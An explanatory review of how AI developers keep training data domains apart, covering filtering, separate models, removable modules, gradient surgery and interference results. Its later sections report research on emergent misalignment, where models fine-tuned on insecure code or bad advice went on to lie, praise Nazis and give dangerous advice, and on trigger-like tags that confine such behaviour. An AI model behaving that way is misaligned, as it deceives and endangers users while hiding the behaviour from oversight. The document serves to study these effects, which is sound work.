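# Separating incompatible data domains into isolated models: methods, costs and the comparison with filtering

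## What it means to keep data domains apart

In the training of AI language models, data isolation means letting a given body of text change only one model, or only one part of a model. Developers consider it when they don't want a single model to learn all their data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a developer who wants to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model that can discuss advanced virology, and everyone else a model that can't. The laboratory may need the knowledge to develop a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen. The two models should be equally good on every other subject.

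Companies now mostly handle this with safeguards around one model. Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general release, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get, are the same model under different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Both therefore contain any virology the model has learned, and a user who gets past the safeguards can reach it. To change what the model contains, a developer has to change the training. Filtering, which removes the virology papers before training starts, works for the public version but leaves the laboratory without a model trained on them. A developer who relies on filtering must therefore train two models, and training even one at the frontier is very expensive.

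A domain is a body of training data that a developer treats as a unit, such as virology papers, source code or one owner's documents. Domains are incompatible when someone has a reason to keep a single model from learning them together.

### Four kinds of incompatibility

Training a model on two domains together may slow its learning of each. Each training step changes many of the model's parameters, so a step that improves its French may undo a little of what it had learned about the programming language Lisp. This loss is called interference, and it depends partly on the order of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which adding a domain late in training damaged existing capabilities, while mixing the same domain in from the start did not. Domains can also help each other, which is called transfer, so separating data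 to avoid interference also gives up some transfer.

Dangerous knowledge is easier to isolate when it sits mostly in one domain, as in virology, than when it comes from combining domains. A chemistry course and a set of equipment manuals might each be harmless, but a model that has learned both might work out something dangerous that neither contains. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that large models may rebuild deleted knowledge in this way from benign facts and general reasoning. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Bad behaviour might arise similarly, if a habit learned from one body of text turns up in answers about something else.

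Domains may also contradict each other. Suppose 70 per cent of the relevant documents in a collection give an old dosage for a drug and 30 per cent give the revised one. Unless the surrounding text shows which guideline applies, a model trained to predict text scores best by assigning the two dosages probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It would then give a doctor the wrong dosage most of the time, even if neither set of documents is dangerous or hard to learn.

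Finally, a law or license may forbid pooling data. Privacy law may stop a hospital from adding its patient records to a shared training run, or a firm may license its code for use only in its own model. Roland and colleagues include Lisp in their experiments as a stand-in for a niche or proprietary codebase. Such restrictions on pooling apply even if the data is harmless or would improve the model on other subjects.

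A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. A larger model may have enough capacity for two domains that interfere, but it will also have enough for the dangerous one. Adding dates and place names to each document may resolve a contradiction without fixing a licence breach. Separate models for two owners may satisfy both, but a person with access to both models can still combine the information. A method that removes a capability may also fail to respect a permission. In their main test of removable modules, Roland and colleagues let text from the restricted domains update the shared part of the network about half the time. That may be acceptable if the aim is a model that is poor at virology, but not if a contract says the text must have no influence on the shared model.

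### How a model stores what it learns

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes a stretch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average over a body of text is the cross-entropy loss, which most of the experiments on isolation use as their measure.

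Training lowers the loss in small steps. For a batch of text, the computer works out the gradient, a list that shows for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. In an ordinary run, this update changes nearly the whole network on every batch, so a virology paper adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for cookery and contract law. After training, nobody can easily identify which parameters hold the virology. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which starts from random parameters and uses an enormous general collection of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that uses chosen examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain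 requests.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. In its simplest form the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h)

where h is the list of numbers that represents one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and σ is a simple non-linear function. One row of W₁ together with the matching column of W₂ makes up a neuron, and the output is the sum of what all the neurons contribute. Because it is a sum, a developer can add a group of neurons or delete one without redesigning the rest. This makes the MLP a natural home for removable modules, and Roland and colleagues, in the blog post that accompanies their paper, describe their own modules as just additional neurons.

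A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP with several, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The name is misleading because an ordinary router learns to divide tokens among the experts in whatever way lowers the loss, and Roland and colleagues note that this does not reliably separate them by domain. A developer who wants a virology expert has to impose that separation. "Expert" can also mean a complete model trained mainly on one domain.

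Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It freezes an existing parameter table W and learns a correction BA, so that the model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. A correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The correction is called an adapter, and a developer can attach or detach it without changing the base model. An adapter may be too small to learn a domain on the scale of pretraining.

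Post-hoc unlearning starts with a finished model that has already learned the unwanted material. The developer prepares forget data, which represent the capability to remove, and retain data, which represent what to keep. The developer then trains the model further to make it worse on the forget data, for example by pushing its predictions towards uniform guessing, while trying to preserve its performance on the retain data. Siddiqui and colleagues collect studies in which supposedly unlearned material came back, sometimes by accident.

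### Capability control as a separate goal

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Siddiqui and colleagues argue that there is still reason to remove knowledge, because capability control and alignment are different goals. They use "alignment" to mean making a model follow human intent and values, which depend on context. A request that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that should hold in every context, even against a determined adversary. For example, they say that no framing should get a model to give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

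The contrast depends on that meaning of alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several uses of the term, and in one of them, aligning a system means making it better at its tasks. Alignment in that sense doesn't conflict with context or require a hard limit.

Much of the practical case for keeping data domains apart rests on the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it. A model that refuses to explain something may still have the knowledge to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, cites work by Jain and colleagues that describes safety fine-tuning as a wrapper over capabilities that remain. Further fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can disable any guardrail outside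 the model and, as Anthropic pointed out in a July 2026 statement on such models, nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

Siddiqui and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would keep its own harmful capabilities in check, so separate control would be redundant. They reply that attackers exploit judgement that depends on context, and that a hard backstop is safer. This is persuasive for existing models but less so for the model in the objection, which by assumption would recognise a harmful request however it was framed. The second is that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse that removing the hazardous part must damage general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to recover stops most attackers, whose resources are limited. That seems right, though it leaves open how much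 harder a developer can make recovery and how much performance would be lost.

Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control, not alignment proper, causes most of the performance loss known as the "alignment tax". There is little evidence for this. Models that refuse harmless requests fit the conjecture, but the researchers say that current post-training mixes the two goals so thoroughly that it is difficult to isolate the source of the loss.

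The virology laboratory also doesn't quite fit the definition used by Siddiqui and colleagues. They want prohibitions that apply regardless of context, while the developer in the example wants to give the laboratory knowledge that the public may not have. The two can be reconciled if the hard limit applies to a particular deployment. The public version then lacks the virology knowledge however anyone phrases the request, and the developer decides who gets the other version before anyone types a prompt. Siddiqui and colleagues also don't rely on training alone. They want controls on the data, the learning process and the deployed system together. Controls on the deployed system matter because a model that never learned a subject may still be able to look it up online.

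### The options

A developer can choose among six broad arrangements. The table starts with the two that produce a single model for everyone, followed by complete separation and then arrangements with progressively more sharing.

| Option | Shared | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| One model on everything | All data and all parameters | Nothing |
| One filtered model | All parameters, among the domains that remain | The excluded domain, which never enters the model |
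| Wholly separate models | No parameters, though each run may use the same general text | Each domain, in its own model |
| Branched copies | A partly trained model, up to the point where the developer copies it | Whatever each copy learns after the split |
| Experts trained apart and joined | Usually a common starting model, and a combined system at the end | The training of each expert on its own domain |
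| Removable modules in one network | Most parameters and a single training run | Each restricted domain, as far as possible, in its own module |

The categories overlap. LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model are a kind of branching, since each adapter learns its domain after general training has finished, but they are used more like removable modules. The approach in the last row depends on gradient routing, which means controlling which parameters each training example may update. GRAM, which Roland and colleagues propose, belongs in that row. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

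### What to ask of each method

Each of these arrangements gives a model a capability profile, the set of things that a particular version can do. The laboratory version's profile includes virology, and the public version's does not. A method has to keep what belongs in the profile and remove what doesn't, and researchers usually check both by measuring loss on text that the model has not trained on. Raw loss is hard to compare between domains because the last small improvements take far more computing than the early ones. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data, find the point in its training at which it reached the same loss as the model being tested, and express that point as a fraction of the full run. A ratio of 0.5 means that the tested model matches the ordinary one halfway through training. A good public version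 would score near 1 on general text and far lower on virology. Loss is still a proxy, because it measures how well a model predicts virology papers and does not directly measure how much it would help a person in a laboratory.

Low performance on a removed domain may only mean that the capability is hidden. A relearning test fine-tunes the model on the removed material and measures how quickly the capability returns. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how much text was used, because a method that passes a small test could easily fail a larger one. Roland and colleagues use about half a million tokens per domain, which they describe as simulating a limited adversary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a test on filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters that ran for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens about biological threats, about 600 times as much text.

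The resources a method requires include training, the memory to serve several versions, and the engineering work of running an unusual system. These can grow quickly with the number of domains. If a developer can switch four domains on or off independently, there are 2⁴, or 16, capability profiles, and offering them all through filtering alone would take 16 training runs. A developer who needs only a laboratory version and a public version needs far fewer resources, so the requirements of a method depend on how many profiles people want.

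Keeping domains apart assumes that the developer knows which documents belong to which domain, but in practice there are errors and gaps in the labels, known as label noise. Siddiqui and colleagues say that filtering needs near-perfect recall, meaning that it must catch almost every document that contributes to the capability, whereas methods that intervene in the learning itself can often work from an incomplete but accurate set of examples. The virology collection in the experiments by Roland and colleagues holds about 40 million tokens. A filter that missed 5 per cent of it would leave about 2 million tokens in the training data, four times as much as their relearning attack uses. A model would probably learn less from those tokens scattered through billions of others than from the same number presented together, but it would still learn something. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight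 AI Model Risk Management* adds that nobody yet knows whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, a filter that is good enough for one generation of models may miss too much for the next.

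## How domains compete when one model learns them together

Two domains interfere in a shared model when training on them pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. They can also interfere because the model is too small to store everything in both. A developer can sometimes fix the problem by changing how training combines the updates from each domain, without splitting the domains into separate models.

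### Conflicting gradients

Each domain has its own loss and so its own gradient. Researchers compare two gradients by taking their inner product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the inner product is positive, a small gradient descent step on one domain also lowers the loss on the other. If it is zero, the step leaves the other domain's loss almost unchanged. If it is negative, the step raises the other domain's loss, and the gradients are said to conflict.

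Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1). The inner product is 1 × (−3) + 0 × 1 = −3, so the gradients conflict. Ordinary mixed training adds them to get (−2, 1). It then takes a step of size η in the opposite direction, −η(−2, 1). For a small step, the losses change by about

domain 1: −η[1 × (−2) + 0 × 1] = +2η

domain 2: −η[(−3) × (−2) + 1 × 1] = −7η

The model gets better at domain 2 and worse at domain 1 because g₂ is more than three times as long as g₁. If g₂ were (−0.5, 1), the gradients would still conflict, but a step based on their sum would improve both domains. Domains with conflicting gradients always slow each other down, but the model doesn't always get worse at one of them.

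Gradient surgery, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, give the rule as

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and the same with the two domains swapped. Here ‖g₂‖² is the inner product of g₂ with itself, which is 10 in the example. The new gradients are

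g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3)

g₂′ = (−3, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

Their sum is (0.1, 1.3). A step based on it changes the loss by about −0.1η on domain 1 and −η on domain 2, so both improve.

Each domain still improves only a tenth as much as it would have from training by itself, since a step on its own gradient alone would have lowered the loss by η on domain 1 or 10η on domain 2. The fraction shrinks as the gradients become more directly opposed. If they point in exactly opposite directions, surgery removes everything and learning stops, whereas two separate models could each take a full step. With three or more domains, removing a conflict with one domain can also bring back a conflict with another.

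### Competition for capacity

A model has a limited number of parameters, so two domains may compete for capacity even if their gradients rarely conflict. Transfer between the domains reduces the capacity they need. If the model learns that they share facts or grammar, it can store that information once and use it in both.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether this happens in practice. They made several copies of a vocabulary, so that "apple" had a different token number in each copy, and divided ordinary English web text evenly among them. Since the text in each copy was statistically identical, a model could in principle learn English once and apply it to every copy, but the models mostly didn't. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed about five times as many training steps to reach a given loss as it did with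 one copy. The final loss also rose with the number of copies at all six model sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters.

Howe and Wingate's model learned English less efficiently when they paired the original English data with Russian, or with more English under a second vocabulary. When they paired it with random tokens, the model learned English as well as it had from English alone. Random tokens contain almost nothing to learn, so they take up little capacity however many there are. A developer therefore can't judge from token count alone how much a new domain will interfere with learning the others.

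The networks were capable of sharing, because the slowdown disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave all the copies of each word the same starting values, even though training could still have moved the copies apart. Showing the model the same passage in two vocabularies was much less effective. The model quickly learned to translate between them almost perfectly, but for most of the numbers of copies tested, it still learned English no more efficiently. So a model that can translate between two domains may still store much of their common content twice.

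To measure sharing in more realistic data, Howe and Wingate compare three training runs with the same architecture and settings:

- One presentation of the data alone, such as English text. This shows what the model can achieve when it devotes all its capacity to that presentation.
- All the presentations together with a shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. This is how developers normally train.
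- All the presentations together, but with a separate tokenizer and vocabulary for each.

They treat the run with separate tokenizers as a baseline without sharing or interference. No token appears in more than one presentation, so training on one presentation can't directly change the stored values for the words in another. If normal training does better than this baseline, the model is sharing some of what it learns across presentations. If it does worse, the presentations are interfering with each other in ways that separation would prevent.

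The baseline only partly isolates the presentations, because separate tokenizers divide only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. All the presentations share the attention and MLP layers and still compete for capacity there. The larger vocabulary also adds parameters, which might explain part of any advantage over normal training. Two entirely separate models would be a cleaner comparison.

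For the multilingual test, Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 million to 620 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia. The normal bilingual models did worse in English than the English-only models but slightly better than the baseline, so the languages were sharing a little. Their lead over the baseline narrowed quickly during training. Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger models, partly because the bigger ones they tested had too little training for their size.

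The other test used facts about 15,000 invented people. Each fact appeared both in a short biography and as a question with its answer. A 35-million-parameter model trained only on the biographies could later complete 83.8 per cent of the facts. Training on both formats reduced this to 18.8 per cent with a shared tokenizer and 51.5 per cent with separate tokenizers, so separating the vocabularies recovered about half of the loss. Accuracy on the questions was close to 100 per cent throughout, and Howe and Wingate conclude that more of the model's capacity went to the less ambiguous format.

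Both formats contained the same facts, so this should have been an easy case for transfer. The most likely reason it turned out worse than the bilingual case is that the model ran out of capacity. Howe and Wingate had chosen the number of people so that a model of this size couldn't memorise them all, whereas the bilingual models probably had spare capacity. If so, a larger model might remove the damage without separating the data. But it may still not share facts between domains. Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which frontier models without a thinking mode consistently failed to recall facts in one language that Wikipedia gave only in another.

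Mixing domains can also help some and harm others in the same run. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TinyR1-32B-Preview*, fine-tuned separate copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding and science, and another copy on all three. The mixed model scored higher than the specialists in mathematics (75.3 against 73.1) and science (65.7 against 64.5), but lower in coding (61.0 against 63.4). The averages were almost level, at 67.3 for the mixed model and 67.0 for the specialists.

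### Mathematics and chat in one training run

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Interference can be severe here because different domains reward different behaviour. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, correct mathematics answers earned a reward, while a separate model scored chat answers for quality.

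One study trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each domain alone and on an equal mixture. The model trained only on mathematics averaged 61.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 58.9 for the mixed model. The model trained only on chat averaged 47.9 in chat, compared with 38.0 for the mixed model. Even when mathematics made up 90 per cent of the prompts, the mixed model scored lower in mathematics than the model trained only on mathematics.

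The chat result is less clear than the averages suggest because the whole gap comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2. In this test, another model compares each answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. The chat specialist scored 57.2 and the mixed model scored 26.2. The mixed model did slightly better on one of the other two chat tests and slightly worse on the other. Mixing may have damaged a particular style of answering more than it damaged conversation in general.

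Training on one domain after the other also caused problems. A model that learned mathematics after chat lost some of its chat ability. Learning mathematics first made chat harder to learn, and the model reached only 38.3. Cai and colleagues connect this with the variety of the model's outputs. Mathematics training tends to narrow the model's choice of next token, while chat training tends to widen it, so a model that learns mathematics first has fewer alternatives to explore when chat training begins.

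Their remedy applies gradient surgery separately to each module, such as the attention block or MLP in a given layer, which are ordinary parts of the network and do not belong to particular domains. The inner product of two domains' gradients over the whole model is the sum of the inner products for its parts. If one part contributes −5 and another +5, the total is zero, and surgery on the whole gradient leaves the conflict in the first part unresolved. If the total is negative, surgery alters the gradient everywhere, including in parts where the domains agree. Applying surgery to each module separately avoids both errors.

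With this method, the mixed model scored 60.0 in mathematics and 50.6 in chat. The chat score is higher than the specialist's and nearly matches the 50.7 of a chat specialist trained for twice as long. The extra calculation took about 163 seconds in a run of roughly 30 hours, but the system also has to hold a separate gradient for each domain in memory.

The benefit of modular surgery varied by model when Cai and colleagues added precise instruction following as a third domain. Surgery raised the overall average from 27.3 to 32.6 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 44.6 to 45.0 on Qwen, because plain mixing had improved there. Plain mixing's chat average on Qwen rose from 38.0 with two domains to 49.3 with three, so adding more varied data gave most of the improvement that surgery had given before.

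### Interference that whole-model gradients miss

Conflicting gradients don't account for all the damage. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on code, then mathematics, then question answering and finally creative writing. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. Yet during mixed training, the inner product of the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering, normalized by their lengths, stayed close to zero, so the two domains looked unrelated by that measure.

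Training a specialist on one domain also left between 77 and 89 per cent of its parameters almost unchanged. Ding and colleagues took the tenth of neurons in each layer that changed most in each specialist and compared these sets for every pair of domains. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was always below 0.19, and chance alone would give about 0.05. So the neurons that changed most were mostly different for each domain.

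The model did, however, use many of the same neurons for mathematics and question answering. Among the most active 10% of neurons in each domain, the overlap was 0.515. Ding and colleagues call these shared active routes. Training on question answering can alter a neuron that mathematics training barely changed but that the model still relies on for mathematics.

A local approximation explains how this can happen with unrelated gradients. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss on the earlier domain changes by approximately

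ΔL = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the earlier domain's gradient and H describes how that gradient changes from place to place. After long training on mathematics, g should be small, because the model is near the bottom of a valley in the loss. The H term can still be large if later training pushes the model up a steep side of the valley. When Ding and colleagues measured steepness at the end of the mathematics stage, it was 4.5 to 7.4 times as great along the direction they had selected as along random ones. At the end of the question-answering stage the measurement was negative, however, so this supports their explanation only at some points in training.

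The evidence from repairs is stronger. Ding and colleagues selected the 1.3 per cent of MLP neurons that both domains used, that question answering had changed a lot, and that the two domains had changed in opposing directions. Undoing the question-answering changes in those neurons recovered 20.4 per cent of the lost mathematics accuracy, while undoing the same amount at random recovered none. A larger selection of 9.8 per cent, which included attention parameters, recovered 57.4 per cent and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

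A short return to mathematics after all four stages worked better still, raising the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04 with little change elsewhere. The quick recovery suggests that later training had disrupted the skill without erasing it. These are single training runs, as Ding and colleagues point out, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

They also found substantial transfer from code to mathematics. Training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.19 to 59.63, about 70 per cent of the gain from training on mathematics itself. But the model trained on code and then mathematics scored 66.49 after the mathematics stage, no better than the 66.84 of the model trained only on mathematics. If this holds more widely, isolating a domain loses the most transfer when that domain has little training data of its own.

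### Separation or repair

The table compares a specialist in each domain with one model after plain mixed training and one model after a repair. Cai and colleagues repaired the two-domain Qwen model with modular surgery, and Ding and colleagues repaired theirs by briefly returning to mathematics after training in sequence. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Domain | Specialist | Plain mixing | One repaired model |
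|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Cai and colleagues) | 61.3 | 58.9 | 60.0 |
| Chat (Cai and colleagues) | 47.9 | 38.0 | 50.6 |
| Mathematics (Ding and colleagues) | 66.8 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Code (Ding and colleagues) | 52.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Question answering (Ding and colleagues) | 63.3 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| Creative writing (Ding and colleagues) | 86.2 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

If every request went to the right specialist, the four models from Ding and colleagues would average 67.3, compared with 66.4 for their single repaired model. That 0.9-point gain is small given that it requires storing and serving four models, and a system that sometimes chose the wrong specialist could easily lose it. In these results, the case for separation is strongest for code, where the specialist is still 1.6 points ahead after the repair.

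If interference is the only problem, a developer should usually try to repair the shared model before splitting it. The capacity results are the main reason for caution about this advice, because gradient surgery can't add capacity to a model that has run out. In that case, the developer can choose between a larger shared model and several smaller ones, such as copies trained further from a common starting point.

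These repairs aim to make one model good at every domain, so they don't help with dangerous or legally restricted data. Unwanted behaviour may also still spread from one domain into another, even when scores improve.

### Qwen's hybrid model

Alibaba's Qwen team has tried both joint and separate training in products, where the domains were two ways of answering rather than two subjects. A thinking model writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer, while an instruct model answers directly. In joint training, the same question may therefore appear with two very different responses, so the model needs a signal indicating which one to give.

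The first Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, were hybrids that let the user switch between the two modes. Alibaba's launch statement described a training stage called "thinking mode fusion". By July the team had decided to "train Instruct and Thinking models separately so we can get the best quality possible", according to an announcement quoted by Nebius (2025), a company that hosts the models. In its documentation, Qwen confirms the return to separate models and attributes it to community input and further research. The new versions came in three sizes, each with an instruct and a thinking variant. Ding and colleagues used one of the thinking models as the starting point for their experiments.

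Junyang Lin, who used to lead the Qwen team, says in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* that thinking and instruct behaviours conflict. Training rewards a thinking model for using more tokens on a hard problem, whereas customers want an instruct model to be brief, cheap and reliable. Without careful selection of the combined data, he says, the thinking becomes bloated and the direct answers become less crisp. Many commercial customers also still wanted a fast, inexpensive instruct model, which would have been a reason to offer one even if the hybrid had worked perfectly.

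*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) provides some independent evidence of interference. It compared the hybrid Qwen3-8B with an older instruct model and found that the hybrid still reasoned when its thinking mode was off. The hybrid's answers contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which normally appear in the reasoning. The paper recommends fixing this within one model by using more examples of direct answers and training in two phases.

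Qwen reported large improvements in the separate models, but the team had also spent three months updating them. Without a hybrid model trained on the same new data, nobody outside the company can tell how much the separation contributed.

The split also didn't last across the range. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-2B*, a copy of the model card for a 2026 model, states that Qwen3.5 models support both modes again. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud's documentation listed both hybrids, including the commercial Qwen-Plus series, and models that always think before replying.

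## How one model combines separate data into harmful knowledge or behaviour

A model may infer a dangerous fact from documents that don't contain it, and harmful behaviour learned in one domain may appear in others. Separate models prevent these harms only when they come from combining domains, and often a single domain is enough to cause them.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion without writing out the steps or having the relevant information in its prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested the inductive kind, in which a model has to work out a hidden fact from many training examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to predict distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One example put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a large circle around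 Sydney. Distances to other cities narrow the location to Paris. No training example named Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it.

When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about typical food, giving the correct dish a probability of 57 per cent even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

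The other four tasks had the same structure, with mixed results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances to known cities | The identity of five cities | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Individual coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities showed whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time in 22 of 24 cases |
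| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions | A definition of each function | Correct for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value, on average |

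GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training it on them, and it essentially failed at the locations, coins and parity tasks. So the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden information during training, rather than recalling individual examples and solving the puzzle when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers compared them on.

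The researchers nevertheless thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge in this way. The location models were trained on about 5,000 clean examples for each city, but the clues to a real hazard would be scattered among irrelevant documents.

### Combining facts in newer models

Recent experiments have mostly tested the simpler task of linking two facts. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer immediately, the model must link Swift to 1989 and 1989 to Camilo José Cela without writing down the year. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions without written reasoning.

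Those questions used real facts, which may have appeared many times in the pretraining data. New facts seem harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't link two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes link an invented fact to a real one. Similarly, the location models connected a newly inferred city to what they had already learned about food.

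*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) provides some evidence that models can use facts from one stage of training to draw conclusions about examples they see later. It would also be unwise to rely on models failing to combine two facts silently, because most frontier models can now write out their steps. A model that knows both facts can recall the first, write it down and use it to find the second.

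### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. In the training examples, users made ordinary Python requests, and the assistant replied with code that had security flaws, without warning them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This broad change in behaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

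In a control version of the original study's dataset, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on that version showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests, so learning to write insecure code couldn't explain the effect by itself. It seemed to matter that the assistant was harming a user who had not asked for insecure code.

The size of the effect varies a lot between datasets. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. Between 34 and 38 per cent of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning the same model on insecure code produced a rate of only 5.3 per cent.

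These rates depend on another model, the judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Mai and Kaczér count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate for identical answers changed substantially when the judge or threshold changed.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but the paper traced most of this reversal to differences in answer length. Once it corrected for length, the models could become misaligned again. Many experiments show the broad change, but a rate measured with one model and dataset is weak evidence of the rate with another.

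### Why the behaviour spreads

One explanation is that the model already has a general representation of a malicious character, or persona, and that fine-tuning on any kind of harmful answer strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated harmful domains share a small set of directions in the model's internal activations, and that these directions exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

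*Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that training on insecure code can push a model's parameters in similar directions to training on harmful answers about unrelated subjects. At best, a random insecure example ranked above a random secure one on this similarity 86.5 per cent of the time. This transfer is unwanted because learning to write insecure code also makes other harmful answers more likely.

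Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted the alignment of answers from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning.

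Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Li and colleagues also found that the internal directions linked to misalignment were similar for bad medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

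A shared persona may explain why bad behaviour spreads between similar kinds of advice, but it is a less convincing explanation for code. Either way, the distance measure is more useful to a developer, because it gives some warning, before any fine-tuning, of where bad behaviour learned from a domain is likely to appear.

### Hidden compartments

Sometimes a model appears to separate harmful behaviour from the rest of its behaviour by itself. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models entirely on bad medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. When the test questions included this instruction, 12.2 to 22.8 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0 to 1.0 per cent when they did not.

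The models had seen no good examples to contrast with the bad ones, so the instruction alone was enough to create the compartment. However, two rewordings of the instruction still produced misaligned answers in about 10 and 11 per cent of cases. In another test, Saxena trained a model to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". Asking it to begin with "it quacks like a duck" instead produced misaligned answers in 23.8 per cent of cases, compared with 17.5 per cent for the original phrase.

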